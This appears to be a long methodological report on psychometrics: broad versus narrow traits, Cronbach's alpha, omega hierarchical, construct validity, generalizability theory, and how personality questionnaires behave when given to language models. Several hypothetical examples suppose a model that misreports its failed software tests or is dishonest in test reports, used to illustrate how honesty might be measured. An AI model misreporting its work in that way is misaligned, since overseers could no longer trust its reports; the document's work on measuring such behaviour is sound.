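In the 1990s, psychologists who study hiring argued over whether to use broad or narrow measures. Employers mostly want to predict overall job performance, which includes many kinds of behaviour. Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran therefore recommended broad traits such as the Big Five, for explanation as well as prediction, in *Bandwidth-fidelity dilemma in personality measurement for personnel selection* (1996). They attributed the supposed advantages of narrow measures to statistical artefacts. With Frank Schmidt, they had earlier favoured an even broader trait, integrity, which combines parts of three of the Big Five.

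Ones and Viswesvaran also argued that a broad measure can be precise, because bandwidth and fidelity are separate properties. That is true if the test can be long enough. But according to Jose Cortina's calculations, a broader test is always less reliable than a narrower one with the same number of questions.

Schneider, Hough and Dunnette (1996) accepted the matching principle but drew the opposite conclusion from it. They wanted researchers to find out which parts of job performance matter in a given job and match a specific trait to each. An employer who knows only that conscientious people perform better overall can't tell whether they plan better or give up less easily. Schneider et al. thought that researchers who study only broad traits and overall performance would miss much of what causes good work.

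Paunonen, Rothstein and Jackson (1999), in *Narrow reasoning about the use of broad personality measures for personnel selection*, went further and held that using several narrow measures, each with its own weight, is always preferable to using broad ones, even for predicting overall performance. They argued that Ones and Viswesvaran's own data supported this.

A broad score is a set of facets with fixed weights, so facets with weights fitted to the data will predict that data at least as well. They can predict new data less well, because some of the weights will have fitted chance patterns. Fitted weights also gain nothing when every facet matters equally, as in the imaginary example, where they would reach the same .65. The dispute over broad and narrow measures therefore depends on whether real facets differ enough in what they predict.

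Paunonen had tested this on students' lives outside work. In the first of two studies, 96 students who shared rooms in pairs completed 21 narrow scales and five broad ones. He compared how well the scales predicted 13 outcomes, including grades, smoking, traffic violations and a roommate's rating of honesty. He avoided outcomes that restated one of the traits. Both kinds of scale predicted most of the outcomes, but in both studies, adding the narrow scales to the broad ones generally improved prediction much more than the reverse. He corrected for the fact that 21 scales are more likely than five to predict an outcome by chance. However, the narrow scales had 336 questions and the broad ones 60, so part of the narrow scales' advantage may have come from their length.

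The largest comparison is by Judge, Rodell and colleagues (2013), in *Hierarchical Representations of the Five-Factor Model of Personality in Predicting Job Performance*, who combined 410 samples with about 406,000 people. For each of the Big Five, they compared the six NEO facets, DeYoung's two intermediate traits and a single broad score. They did this for overall performance, for performance of the job's core tasks, and for "contextual" performance, such as helping colleagues. The six facets explained the most variance in 13 of the 15 comparisons. These are the results for overall performance in three of the domains:

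| Domain | Variance explained by six facets | Variance explained by one broad score |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 6.8% | 6.7% |
| Openness | 9.0% | 0.6% |
| Extraversion | 16.5% | 4.0% |

Separating the facets of openness improves prediction so much because some correlate with performance in opposite directions. Willingness to re-examine one's values correlated at .15 with overall performance and a tendency to daydream at −.14, so they mostly cancel out in a broad score. All six facets of conscientiousness correlated positively with performance, and separating them improved prediction very little. The broad score, at .26, predicted performance slightly better than the best narrower trait, industriousness, at .24. In 2013, Jesús Salgado and colleagues also reported evidence against narrow measures of conscientiousness.

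Ones and Viswesvaran were therefore about right for conscientiousness, the trait that matters most to employers, but following their advice would lose a lot of information about openness and extraversion. Paunonen and colleagues went too far in saying "always", though several facets together usually predicted at least as well as the broad trait.

The matching principle got mixed support. Judge and colleagues expected broad traits to predict overall performance best, but on average these traits explained 3.0% of the variance in overall performance, 2.2% in core task performance and 4.1% in contextual performance. Real behaviours don't pair with facets as neatly as those in the imaginary example, and a behaviour that looks narrow, such as helping colleagues, may draw on several facets.

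### How wide is a broad scale?

Tests with the same label can differ greatly in length and in how much of the trait they cover. The short form of the NEO inventory has 12 questions per domain, while the full form has 48, eight for each facet. A short scale is likely to leave out parts of the domain. Judge and colleagues point to a well-known ten-question agreeableness scale that covers altruism and sympathy much better than modesty, sincerity and trust. Someone who used it to test whether "agreeable" people are honest might find only a weak relationship, because the scale barely covers sincerity.

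Researchers now sometimes measure each trait with only one to four questions. In a 2012 review, Marcus Credé and colleagues warned that such short scales substantially underestimate how well the Big Five predict behaviour. They can also make a new, narrower test seem to predict something the Big Five don't, when it only makes up for measuring the Big Five poorly. A fair comparison of broad and narrow tests has to account for each test's length and how much it covers.

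### Why a consistent test may be narrow

Test builders usually check internal consistency, the degree to which answers to different questions correlate. The standard measure is Cronbach's alpha. For questions with equal variances, alpha is the Spearman–Brown formula applied to their average correlation. The easiest way to get a high alpha is to ask nearly the same question many times, so a high alpha is not necessarily a good sign.

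Suppose that a test has ten questions, each of which correlates at .20 with some outcome. If the questions correlate at *r* with one another, the total correlates with the outcome at

$$\frac{10 \times .20}{\sqrt{10 + 90r}}$$

| Correlation between questions | Alpha | Correlation of the total with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| .10 | .53 | .46 |
| .30 | .81 | .33 |
| .50 | .91 | .27 |
| .70 | .96 | .23 |

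As the questions become more alike, alpha rises and prediction gets worse, because each question adds less new information. Psychologists call this the attenuation paradox.

Steger, Jankowsky and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions*, showed how the paradox can shape a real test. They had answers from 520 people to 241 questions about health, in five areas. An algorithm then chose 75 questions in three different ways, aiming for consistency, for wide coverage or for a balance of the two. When it aimed for consistency, 12 of the 15 questions on healthy behaviour were about nutrition, and none were about hygiene or the effects of drugs. The wide version included both, as well as fitness. (The algorithm judged coverage partly by how weakly the questions correlated, so the wide version was bound to be less consistent.)

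A test of honesty in language models could narrow in the same way. If most of its questions are about honesty with customers, questions about honesty in test reports may correlate poorly with the rest. A tester who drops the test-report questions to raise alpha would get a more reliable measure of honesty with customers, but would probably still call it "honesty".

A test can be highly consistent because its questions are narrow or because the trait it measures is broad. Testers have to check what the questions cover to tell which. If answers about customers, contracts and code all correlate highly, the trait behind them is probably broad. For scales in general, Clark and Watson advise choosing questions that all correlate moderately with one another, so that they measure one trait without repeating each other.

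### The share due to one general factor

Alpha can also be high when a test measures two unrelated things. For example, a test might have ten questions about honesty with customers and ten about honesty in test reports, with correlations of .60 within each set and zero between the sets. Alpha for all twenty questions would be .89, even though a model's honesty with customers would not predict its honesty in test reports.

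Omega hierarchical avoids this mistake. It is the share of the variance in total scores that is due to one general factor, an unobserved influence on every question in the test. If λ is a question's loading, meaning its correlation with the general factor, and *X* is the total over all the questions, each with a variance of 1, then

$$\omega_h = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

In the conscientiousness test at the start of this section, questions about different parts correlated at .10. If this is entirely due to a general factor that affects all the questions equally, each question's loading on that factor is √.10, or about .316. The twenty loadings add up to 6.32, and the square of that sum is 40. The variance of the total was 67, so omega hierarchical is 40/67, or about .60. The test's reliability was .78, and the remaining .18 comes from the five narrower parts. The example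 with two unrelated kinds of honesty has no general factor, so its omega hierarchical is zero.

This makes it a better guide than alpha to whether one overall score is justified, but it still doesn't measure how broad the test's content is. The twenty questions about orderliness alone would score .87, because a single factor runs through all of them. Steger and colleagues found the same pattern with a related statistic. The general factor's share was .69 in the version they built for consistency, .63 in the balanced version and .38 in the one with the widest coverage. A high value is evidence of a broad trait only if the questions come from situations that really differ.

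### Counting acts and situations

In *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality*, Buss and Craik (1983) proposed measuring breadth from what people do. Under their approach, calling Mary arrogant means that she has performed more arrogant acts than is normal over some period. The description summarizes her conduct but doesn't explain it.

To decide which acts count, they asked students to list things done by, for example, the most dominant people the students knew. Panels then rated how good an example of the trait each act was. Forbidding someone to leave the room was a very good example of dominance, and walking ahead of everybody else was a poor one. Context can be part of the act, since it is aloof to show little emotion when meeting an old friend at the airport, but probably not at a formal ceremony.

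Two people who perform the same number of dominant acts can still differ in breadth, and Buss and Craik suggested two ways to measure this. *Versatility* is the variety of acts through which someone shows a trait. *Situational scope* is "the range or variety of situational contexts in which the individual manifests prototypical acts" of the trait. Prototypical acts are those that people consider good examples of the trait. Someone who is dominant only at home has a smaller scope than someone who is equally dominant at home, at work and in leisure time.

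Situational scope is close to what this report means by breadth. Unlike a correlation, it can describe a single individual, so a developer can use it to assess one model without a large group to compare it with.

Scope also depends on where a person goes, since someone who spends all day at home has no chance to be dominant at work. Buss and Craik therefore also suggested dividing the number of situations in which a person shows the trait by the total number in which that person acts. Testers can avoid this problem with language models by putting every model in the same situations.

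A simple count of the people affected also doesn't show how evenly the behavior is spread among them. In an example Buss and Craik invented, members of a family do unpleasant things to one another, such as teasing or yelling. The grandmother does so 21 times, ten of them to the younger sister and only one to the father. Her count is five relatives out of five, the same as if she had treated everyone alike.

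This would be a serious flaw for honesty, because a model that told the truth once in every kind of work and lied the rest of the time would have the widest possible scope. Testers can instead count the situations in which a model's rate of honest answers reaches a minimum. Of the four imaginary models in the first section, A and B were honest at least 50% of the time in all three kinds of work. With a minimum of 60%, only A would still have the full scope, and with 90% none would. Testers should therefore base the minimum on how much harm a false answer could do, and set it before they see the results.

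## How psychologists test whether a score measures a general trait

A language model might pass an honesty test in every kind of work because it holds honesty as a value, or only because its answers are very short. The pass rate is the same either way, so testers face what psychologists call the problem of validity and need other evidence to decide what the score measures.

In *Alternative metaphors for validity*, Revelle and Garner (2024) write that until about 1955, validity meant how well a test predicted something, and they want psychologists to return to prediction. Five well-chosen questions predicted people's attitudes to gun control with a correlation of .61, compared with .21 for scales of five broad traits. The best question, whether people tend to vote for liberal politicians, correlated at .57 on its own. Such a question helps predict attitudes to gun control, but it doesn't help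 psychologists find out which traits lie behind them.

### What a score means

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is about tests that have no adequate criterion. Psychologists can't determine how anxious someone is from any single behaviour, for example, so they have no right answer to check an anxiety test against. Anxiety is a construct, an attribute that psychologists assume exists and affects how people answer the test.

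Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for predicting sweating, but anyone who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as that ambitious students score higher and also mind failing more. In their example, the test also correlates at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at .55 with how much painful shocks impair students' thinking. It hardly correlates with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

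A construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other constructs and to observable behaviour. Cronbach and Meehl call these laws its nomological network, and testers have to state enough of them for others to check. If a model is broadly honest, it should be honest when it reports on code as well as when it serves customers, but a claim only about its honesty with customers predicts nothing about code. Correct predictions about very different behaviours support a claim more than the same number of correct predictions about similar behaviours.

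When a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the experiment may be at fault. Suppose a model scores high on an honesty questionnaire and then misreports its failed software tests. The questionnaire may not measure honesty, honesty may be narrower than the theory assumed, or the experiment may be flawed. This one result can't show which.

Construct validity can't usually be expressed as one number, but researchers can sometimes set limits on how much of a test's reliable variance reflects the trait. If a supposed test of creativity correlates at .40 with knowledge of arithmetic, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge, then at least 16% of the reliable variance (.40 squared) is irrelevant, and creativity can account for at most 84%. If the test also correlates at .60 with a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity, 36% is a tentative lower limit.

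Validity applies to a particular interpretation of a test's scores. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". For example, the same honesty scores may be good evidence about how a model treats customers and poor evidence about how it reports on code.

For decades, psychologists divided validity into separate types and could choose whichever suited a test. Samuel Messick brought these types together under construct validity. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) names two main threats to construct validity. A test may leave out part of the construct, as when an honesty test covers only honesty toward customers. Its scores may also reflect something irrelevant, such as the length of the answers. Messick also held that evidence about how far scores generalize across tasks and settings determines the limits of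 what they mean.

Psychologists cite Cronbach and Meehl's work more often than they follow it. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that few researchers run the tests it recommends, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### Five sources of evidence

Three American bodies jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*: the APA, which represents psychologists, AERA, which represents education researchers, and the National Council on Measurement in Education, or NCME. The first chapter of the 2014 edition, *Validity*, defines validity as how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. Shepard (2016) defends this definition, partly because a test that suits one purpose may not suit another. The *Validity* chapter describes five sources of evidence for validity.

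Evidence from *content* shows whether a test covers the construct. A test of anxiety that records only bodily reactions, for example, leaves out thoughts and feelings. To check a test of broad honesty, testers could list the kinds of work a model does and ask experts which ones the test covers.

*Response processes* are the ways test takers arrive at their answers. Pupils who apply a memorized procedure can do well on a test of mathematical reasoning without reasoning. Similarly, a model may list its failed software tests only because it is filling in a standard report form. Graders need checking too, since they may reward a confident tone instead of accuracy.

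Evidence from *internal structure* is about whether the answers correlate as the theory predicts. One example is omega hierarchical, the share of variance due to one general factor.

*Relations to other variables* include correlations with other tests and with criteria, and the effects of experiments. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of coaching. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test score, the test may still measure ability, but if only the score improves, the test is a poor measure of it. Similarly, researchers can train a model on an honesty test and check whether its conduct elsewhere changes along with its score.

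Finally, the *consequences* of testing can reveal faults in an interpretation. Suppose a school district keeps children with low scores on a readiness test out of kindergarten. The test may correctly predict who will do well there, but the children with low scores may be the ones who would benefit most from going. The prediction would then be valid without supporting the claim that this use of the test helps children. A bad consequence counts against an interpretation only if it comes from a fault such as missing content or an irrelevant influence on the scores.

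Not every claim needs all five. For a claim that a value is broad, the test's content matters most, because no analysis of a model's answers can make up for situations the test left out.

### Must the attribute exist?

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) offers a simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is a valid measure of temperature because temperature exists and makes mercury expand. On this view, validity is a fact about the test and does not depend on the evidence, as it does under the *Standards*, so researchers with excellent evidence can still be wrong about whether a test is valid.

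The two views can lead to different conclusions about language models. A company that trains its models carefully for honest customer service probably also trains them carefully for honest code reports. The two kinds of honesty would then correlate across companies, even if each model had learned two separate habits. Researchers could predict one kind from the other, even though no single attribute inside the models caused both.

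Researchers could test for a common cause by training a model in only one kind of honesty and checking whether another kind changes too. That would be better evidence than a correlation between different companies' models, so Borsboom and colleagues are right to emphasize causes. But if holding a value only means making choices that follow it, the value is a summary of behaviour and can't cause that behaviour. No test of it could then be valid by their definition, which requires the trait to cause the scores. Testers can still ask how well the situations they sampled represent the rest, which may be all a company needs to know before deploying a model.

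### Traits and methods

Every test measures a trait by some method, and both affect the scores. To separate them, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, recommend measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. One of their examples is a 1934 study of schoolchildren by Kelley and Krey, who used classmates' ratings and a word-association test. These are the results for two of the traits, with each measure's reliability in brackets:

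| | Courtesy, classmates | Honesty, classmates | Courtesy, word test | Honesty, word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, classmates | (.82) | | | |
| Honesty, classmates | .74 | (.80) | | |
| Courtesy, word test | .13 | .14 | (.28) | |
| Honesty, word test | .06 | .12 | .27 | (.38) |

Campbell and Fiske look for four things in such a matrix:

- Two methods of measuring the same trait should correlate well above zero.
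- They should correlate more highly than different traits measured by different methods.
- They should also correlate more highly than different traits measured by the same method.
- The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researchers use.

The fourth criterion requires at least three traits, and these results fail the other three criteria. The two measures of honesty correlate at only .12, below the .14 between classmates' ratings of honesty and the word test's score for courtesy. Classmates' ratings of honesty and courtesy correlate at .74, so a child's honesty rating depends much more on who did the rating and how than on what the word test scores as honesty.

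The word test is also unreliable, which lowers its correlations. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities corrects for this. The correction raises the correlation between the two measures of honesty to .12/√(.80 × .38), or .22, but it also raises the correlation between classmates' ratings of honesty and courtesy to .91, so the scores still depend more on the method than on the trait.

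Strong method effects can make a narrow attitude look broad. Burwen and Campbell interviewed 57 people to find out whether attitudes to authority are general. In the interviews, attitudes to fathers and to bosses correlated at .64, which most readers would probably have taken as evidence of a general attitude if they had seen nothing else. But Burwen and Campbell also had people describe the same figures on a checklist of traits. Attitudes to bosses in the interview correlated at −.10 with attitudes to bosses on the checklist. When attitudes to one figure were measured by interview and attitudes to the other by checklist, the correlations between fathers and bosses were only .19 and .08. Campbell and Fiske concluded that there was no evidence of a general attitude to authority.

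Some traits, such as assertiveness, do better. Among 124 trainee clinical psychologists, self-ratings of assertiveness correlated at .46 with ratings by teammates who had lived with the trainee for six days. That was higher than the correlations between assertiveness and the other traits in the main comparison, even when the same method measured both traits.

If two methods disagree, one or both may be measuring the trait badly. Campbell and Fiske also mention the possibility that the trait is not a single thing and that people respond differently to each kind of test. For example, *Consistency Within and Across Situations* reports that after treatment, people with a snake phobia can often approach a snake and report no fear while their hearts still race.

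Testers of language models should therefore vary the method and the situation separately. They could ask a model what it would write in a code report and also have it write one, then do the same for a reply to a customer's complaint. If the two methods give different results within each situation, the method is affecting the scores. If they give the same results within each situation but the model is honest in only one, its honesty is narrow.

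### Comparing two populations

Scores from two populations are comparable only if the test works the same way in both. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. It requires that individuals with the same level of the trait have the same chance of each score, whichever population they come from. For a single question, a common model is

$$x = \tau + \lambda\theta + e$$

Here *x* is the answer, θ is the individual's level of the trait and *e* is noise. The intercept τ is the average answer when θ is zero, and the slope λ is how much the answer rises with each unit of the trait.

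Suppose that people and language models rate the statement "I admit my mistakes" from 1 to 5. The slope of the rating on honesty is .8 in both populations, but the intercept is 3.0 for people and 3.6 for models because training has taught the models to describe themselves favourably. Models will then rate themselves .6 points higher, on average, than equally honest people. A tester who used the human intercept for both would wrongly conclude that these models were .75 units (.6/.8) more honest.

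Psychologists distinguish several degrees of invariance. It is configural if the same questions measure the same traits in both populations, metric if the slopes also match, and scalar if the intercepts match as well. Metric invariance is enough for comparing how strongly a trait relates to something else, but comparing averages requires scalar invariance, so anyone who compares a model's questionnaire score with human averages is assuming it. The populations can also be two families of models, or one set of models under two system prompts.

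One way to check is to match individuals from the two populations on their total scores and see whether they still answer a particular question differently. The *Standards* call this differential item functioning. For example, an employment test with unnecessarily difficult words may underestimate applicants who are still learning English. If training raises a model's answers to every question in proportion to that question's slope, the check misses it, because no question stands out and the model looks more honest. Testers need evidence from outside the questionnaire to detect this.

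Intercepts can differ widely when language models are the raters. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, had 11 models rate 189 interviews for symptoms of depression and compared the results with the participants' own questionnaires. In typical set-ups, two of the models ranked participants almost equally well, but for every 100 people like those in the study, one would flag 24 as probably depressed and the other would flag 80. Reversing the meaning of the answer letters changed the share of people flagged for the same interviews by a median of 21 percentage points.

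### Separating models from situations

Cronbach, Gleser and others developed generalizability theory to measure several influences on a score at once. To apply it to honesty, a tester puts every model in the same situations and samples its behaviour several times in each. The theory treats these models and situations as random samples from larger sets, and splits each observation into five parts:

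$$X = \mu + \text{model} + \text{situation} + \text{model} \times \text{situation} + \text{residual}$$

The average of all scores is μ. The model effect is the difference between a model's average and μ, and the situation effect is the difference between a situation's average and μ. The interaction is how much higher or lower a model scores in a situation than those averages predict. The residual is the variation in score between repeated tests of the same model in the same situation.

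The four imaginary models in the first section's table gave honest answers 76.3% of the time on average. Model A's average was 6.3 points higher, and the average for reports on code was 31.3 points lower, so those averages predict 51.3% for model A's code reports. The actual figure was 60%, which makes the interaction 8.7 points.

The variance of each effect is a variance component. Researchers estimate the components from mean squares, which are sums of squared differences divided by the number of independent differences. Suppose a study takes five samples from each model in each of ten situations, and the mean squares are 7.10 for models, 2.10 for the interaction and .60 for repeated samples. The estimate of the residual component is .60. The expected mean square for the interaction equals the residual component plus five times the interaction component, so the estimate of the interaction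 component is (2.10 − .60)/5 = .30. The expected mean square for models exceeds the one for the interaction by 50 times the model component, because each model has 50 samples, so the estimate of the model component is (7.10 − 2.10)/50 = .10.

With these components, two samples of behaviour from the same situation correlate at .40 across models, because they share the model effect and the interaction. This correlation reflects temporal stability. Samples from different situations share only the model effect, so they correlate at .10, which reflects cross-situational consistency.

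The generalizability coefficient is the expected share of the differences between models' average scores that would hold under a fresh sample of situations and observations:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{m}}{\sigma^2_{m} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{ms}}{n_s} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{e}}{n}}$$

The numerator is the model component. The interaction component is divided by the number of situations, *n*ₛ, and the residual component by the total number of observations of each model, *n*. A tester who can afford 50 observations per model has several options:

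| Design | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 50 samples in one situation | .10 / (.10 + .30 + .012) | .24 |
| 5 samples in each of 10 situations | .10 / (.10 + .03 + .012) | .70 |
| 1 sample in each of 50 situations | .10 / (.10 + .006 + .012) | .85 |

Repeating the same situation reduces only the residual. With ten situations, even taking 50 samples in each would raise the coefficient only from .70 to .76. The last design gives the most dependable average, but without repeated samples the tester can't separate the interaction from the residual.

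Real tests of people show the same tradeoff. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory and Performance Assessment* reports a test in which raters scored people's work on several tasks. The variance component was .298 for persons and .493 for the interaction of persons with tasks, while differences between raters hardly mattered. Using ten tasks with one rater each, instead of five tasks with three raters each, raises the coefficient from .73 to .82 and reduces the number of ratings per person from fifteen to ten.

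In Lin's study of depression ratings, stable differences between participants accounted for only 10.5% of the variance in scores, while the choice of language model accounted for 30.0%. Lin found this weakness by using several models, wordings and answer formats; repeated ratings by one model would not have revealed it.

The generalizability coefficient leaves out the situation component, because a situation that lowers every model's score equally doesn't change the models' order. But that component matters if a company wants to know whether a model reaches a set level of honesty, so the index of dependability adds it to the denominator, divided by the number of situations. If the situation component were .50, the index for ten situations would be .10/(.10 + .05 + .03 + .012), or .52, compared with a coefficient of .70. The two are closer in an example from NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability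 Theory* (2025), where the index is .68 and the coefficient is .74.

### A dependable average of a narrow trait

A coefficient of .70 does not mean that 70% of a model's honesty is general. Stable differences between models consist of the model component, which is common to all situations, and the interaction, which is specific to particular ones. The common share is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{m}}{\sigma^2_{m} + \sigma^2_{ms}} = \frac{.10}{.10 + .30} = .25$$

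This share is .25 however many situations or samples the tester uses. With five samples in each of 100 situations, the coefficient would reach .96, but the share would still be .25. As with the composite scores discussed earlier, a dependable average is therefore not evidence of breadth.

Prediction is limited in the same way as it was for the children's honesty tests. Even a perfect average of honesty over every situation would correlate at only √.25, or .50, with models' true rates of honesty in one new situation.

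The mistake is easiest to make with a single situation. *Generalizability Theory*, a set of course notes, explains that if researchers treat a condition of measurement as fixed, its interaction with the individual becomes part of the score they want to measure. For 50 samples in one situation, the coefficient is then (.10 + .30)/(.10 + .30 + .012), or .97. That figure is correct for a company interested only in that situation, but the correct figure for a claim about honesty in general is .24. The tester can't calculate .24 from one situation, because the model effect can't be separated from the interaction there.

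The common share also depends on which situations the tester includes, so anyone who reports it should name them.

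## Personality questionnaires given to language models

The easiest way to measure a language model's traits is to give it a questionnaire written for people. The model reads a statement such as "I worry about things" and answers with a number, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Few statements mention a particular setting, so a score can at best show how a model describes itself in general, and researchers disagree about whether it does.

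### Simulated people with reliable scores

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest case for using personality questionnaires on language models. *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published a peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The researchers gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item BFI, and 11 tests of related matters such as mood, aggression and creativity.

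Correlating scores requires many respondents, so the researchers had each model simulate many people. They put one of 50 short self-descriptions before each statement, such as one of someone who loves mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter. Combining these with five ways of introducing the statement and five ways of presenting the answers gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model. The researchers presented each statement separately and recorded the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability.

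A model's scores counted as valid if they were reliable and also passed three checks:

- *Convergent:* scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires had to correlate strongly.
- *Discriminant:* that correlation had to exceed the correlations between different traits by at least .40 on average.
- *Criterion:* scores had to correlate with the 11 other tests about as they do in people. For example, agreeable respondents had to score low on aggression.

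These are some of the results for the first two checks:

| Model | Same trait on both questionnaires | Margin over different traits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, pretrained only | .00 | −.02 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | .28 | .09 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | .82 | .39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .84 | .28 |
| GPT-4o | .90 | .48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | .90 | .51 |

All six models without post-training failed. Among the other twelve, larger models mostly did better, and five reached the margin of .40. Even in the best of them, Flan-PaLM 540B, different traits still correlated at about .39 on average (.90 − .51), compared with about .56 in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

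The correlations describe differences between characters that one model plays. They show that a capable model can keep a character's answers coherent over hundreds of separate questions, but not that the model has lasting traits of its own. The same models could also raise or lower a trait when the prompt included adjectives such as "talkative" or "silent". The criteria were also questionnaires, so a model could pass by knowing which descriptions of people go together.

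Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, also report good validity, though not for a personality test. They used a survey of 13 statements about whether Amazon's product recommendations are useful and easy to understand and whether the respondent will keep buying. To get 500 different completed questionnaires from each of four models, they answered one question at random themselves and had the model answer the rest with all earlier answers in view. GPT-4o's alphas were between .91 and .96.

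If a model picks its first answer at random and keeps its later answers consistent with it, it will get a high alpha even if it has no attitude toward Amazon. GPT-4o did more than repeat one number, since its three scales correlated at only .53 to .62. But the differences between its 500 questionnaires began with a random number, so they aren't evidence of anything lasting about the model.

### Separating a trait from a response bias

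Personality tests usually include some reverse-worded statements. On a neuroticism scale, for example, an anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with the reverse-worded "I keep my cool." *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 often agreed with both a statement and its opposite. GPT-4 had a stronger tendency to agree than 89% of the roughly one million people it was compared with, and the other two models had an even stronger tendency.

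Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turned this observation into a test of what makes models' scores differ. They gave the IPIP-NEO-300 to 56 post-trained models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Each model counted as one respondent and answered without a persona. In their framework, an answer *x* is

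$$x = m + k(\theta - m) + b + e$$

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5), θ is the respondent's level of the trait and *e* is noise. The keying *k* is +1 for a forward-worded statement and −1 for a reversed one. The response bias *b* is a tendency towards high or low numbers whatever the statement means. Over many statements the noise averages out, so a respondent's mean answers to forward and reversed statements are

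$$F = \theta + b \qquad\qquad R = 2m - \theta + b$$

Suppose a model answers 4 to everything. Its *F* and *R* are both 4, which gives a neutral trait level of 3 and a bias of +1. A model that always answers 2 has the same trait level and a bias of −1. If only the forward statements were scored, the first model would look anxious and the second calm.

The constant 2*m* doesn't affect how *F* and *R* vary together across respondents, so their covariance is

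$$\mathrm{Cov}(F,R) = \mathrm{Cov}(\theta + b,\; -\theta + b) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$$

The two terms that involve both θ and *b* cancel. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, the covariance is negative, and if they differ mainly in bias, it is positive. When trait and bias are independent, *F* and *R* each have a variance of σ_θ² + σ_b², and dividing the covariance by this gives the correlation ρ. The share of the differences between respondents that is due to bias then follows:

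$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2} \qquad\qquad \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

The correlations had opposite signs in the two populations:

| Trait | 56 models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | +.61 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | −.82 |

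For neuroticism, the formula gives a bias share of (1 + .68)/2 = 84% in models and (1 − .82)/2 = 9% in people. Across the five traits, the shares range from 81% to 90% in models and from 9% to 16% in people. Five models gave the same number to every statement, but excluding them, the correlations still range from +.55 to +.74.

The cause of the bias is unclear. Some models lean towards high numbers and others towards low ones, so a trained tendency to agree can't explain it. Models might misread reversed statements, many of which contain a "not", but Meyer and colleagues got almost the same correlations after leaving out the reversed statements with negations. However, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as stand-ins for survey respondents, found that several models' answers went wrong mainly on the reversed statements, which fits misreading better than a general tendency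 to agree.

Bias accounts for 84% of the differences between models, not 84% of any one model's answer. If every model were equally and extremely agreeable, the trait variance would be zero and bias would account for all the differences, even though each model really did describe itself as agreeable. But most models' estimated traits in this panel were close to neutral, so the models probably did not share a strong trait that the bias share missed.

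### How much capability helps

Most of the 56 models were small. The 46 open ones had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, with a median of about 7.5 billion. Among these, larger models were only slightly less biased. The size of the bias correlated with the logarithm of the parameter count at between −.14 and −.25 for the five traits, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

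The ten proprietary models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, did better. Their bias was about as small as a typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Their forward and reversed answers still correlated positively, but less strongly than in the open models.

The headline figures therefore come mostly from small open models. Ten proprietary models are too few for a separate estimate, and the 56 models amount to fewer than 56 independent cases because several are different sizes of the same family. I would not assume that bias accounts for 80% or more of the differences between the most capable models, nor, without checking, that it is negligible.

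### Reliability without a trait

Before adding up a scale, testers flip the scores of the reversed statements so that a high number always means more of the trait. A forward statement then contributes θ + *b* and a reversed one θ − *b*. Two statements worded in the same direction have a covariance of σ_θ² + σ_b², and two worded in opposite directions have σ_θ² − σ_b². If a proportion *p* of a long scale is reversed, the average covariance between its statements is close to

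$$\sigma_\theta^2 + (1-2p)^2\,\sigma_b^2$$

Suppose bias makes up 85% of the differences between models and the trait 15%. When no statements are reversed, the average covariance reflects both in full. It falls to 36% of that level when a quarter of the statements are reversed, and to 15% when half are. The same models then seem much less reliable.

Meyer and colleagues use *response orthogonality* to mean the proportion of reversed items, those on which the trait and the bias lead to opposite answers. They compared 29 instruments: the five Big Five scales and 24 measures of risk-taking. Some of the risk-taking measures were choices between gambles, where a model might always pick option B regardless of the gamble. Across the instruments, the proportion of reversed items correlated at −.95 with the average correlation between items. On instruments with few or no reversed items, alpha was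 between .85 and .96. On balanced instruments, the items hardly correlated, and one alpha was −.52. In people, the corresponding correlation was only −.41, and balanced instruments still measured something consistent.

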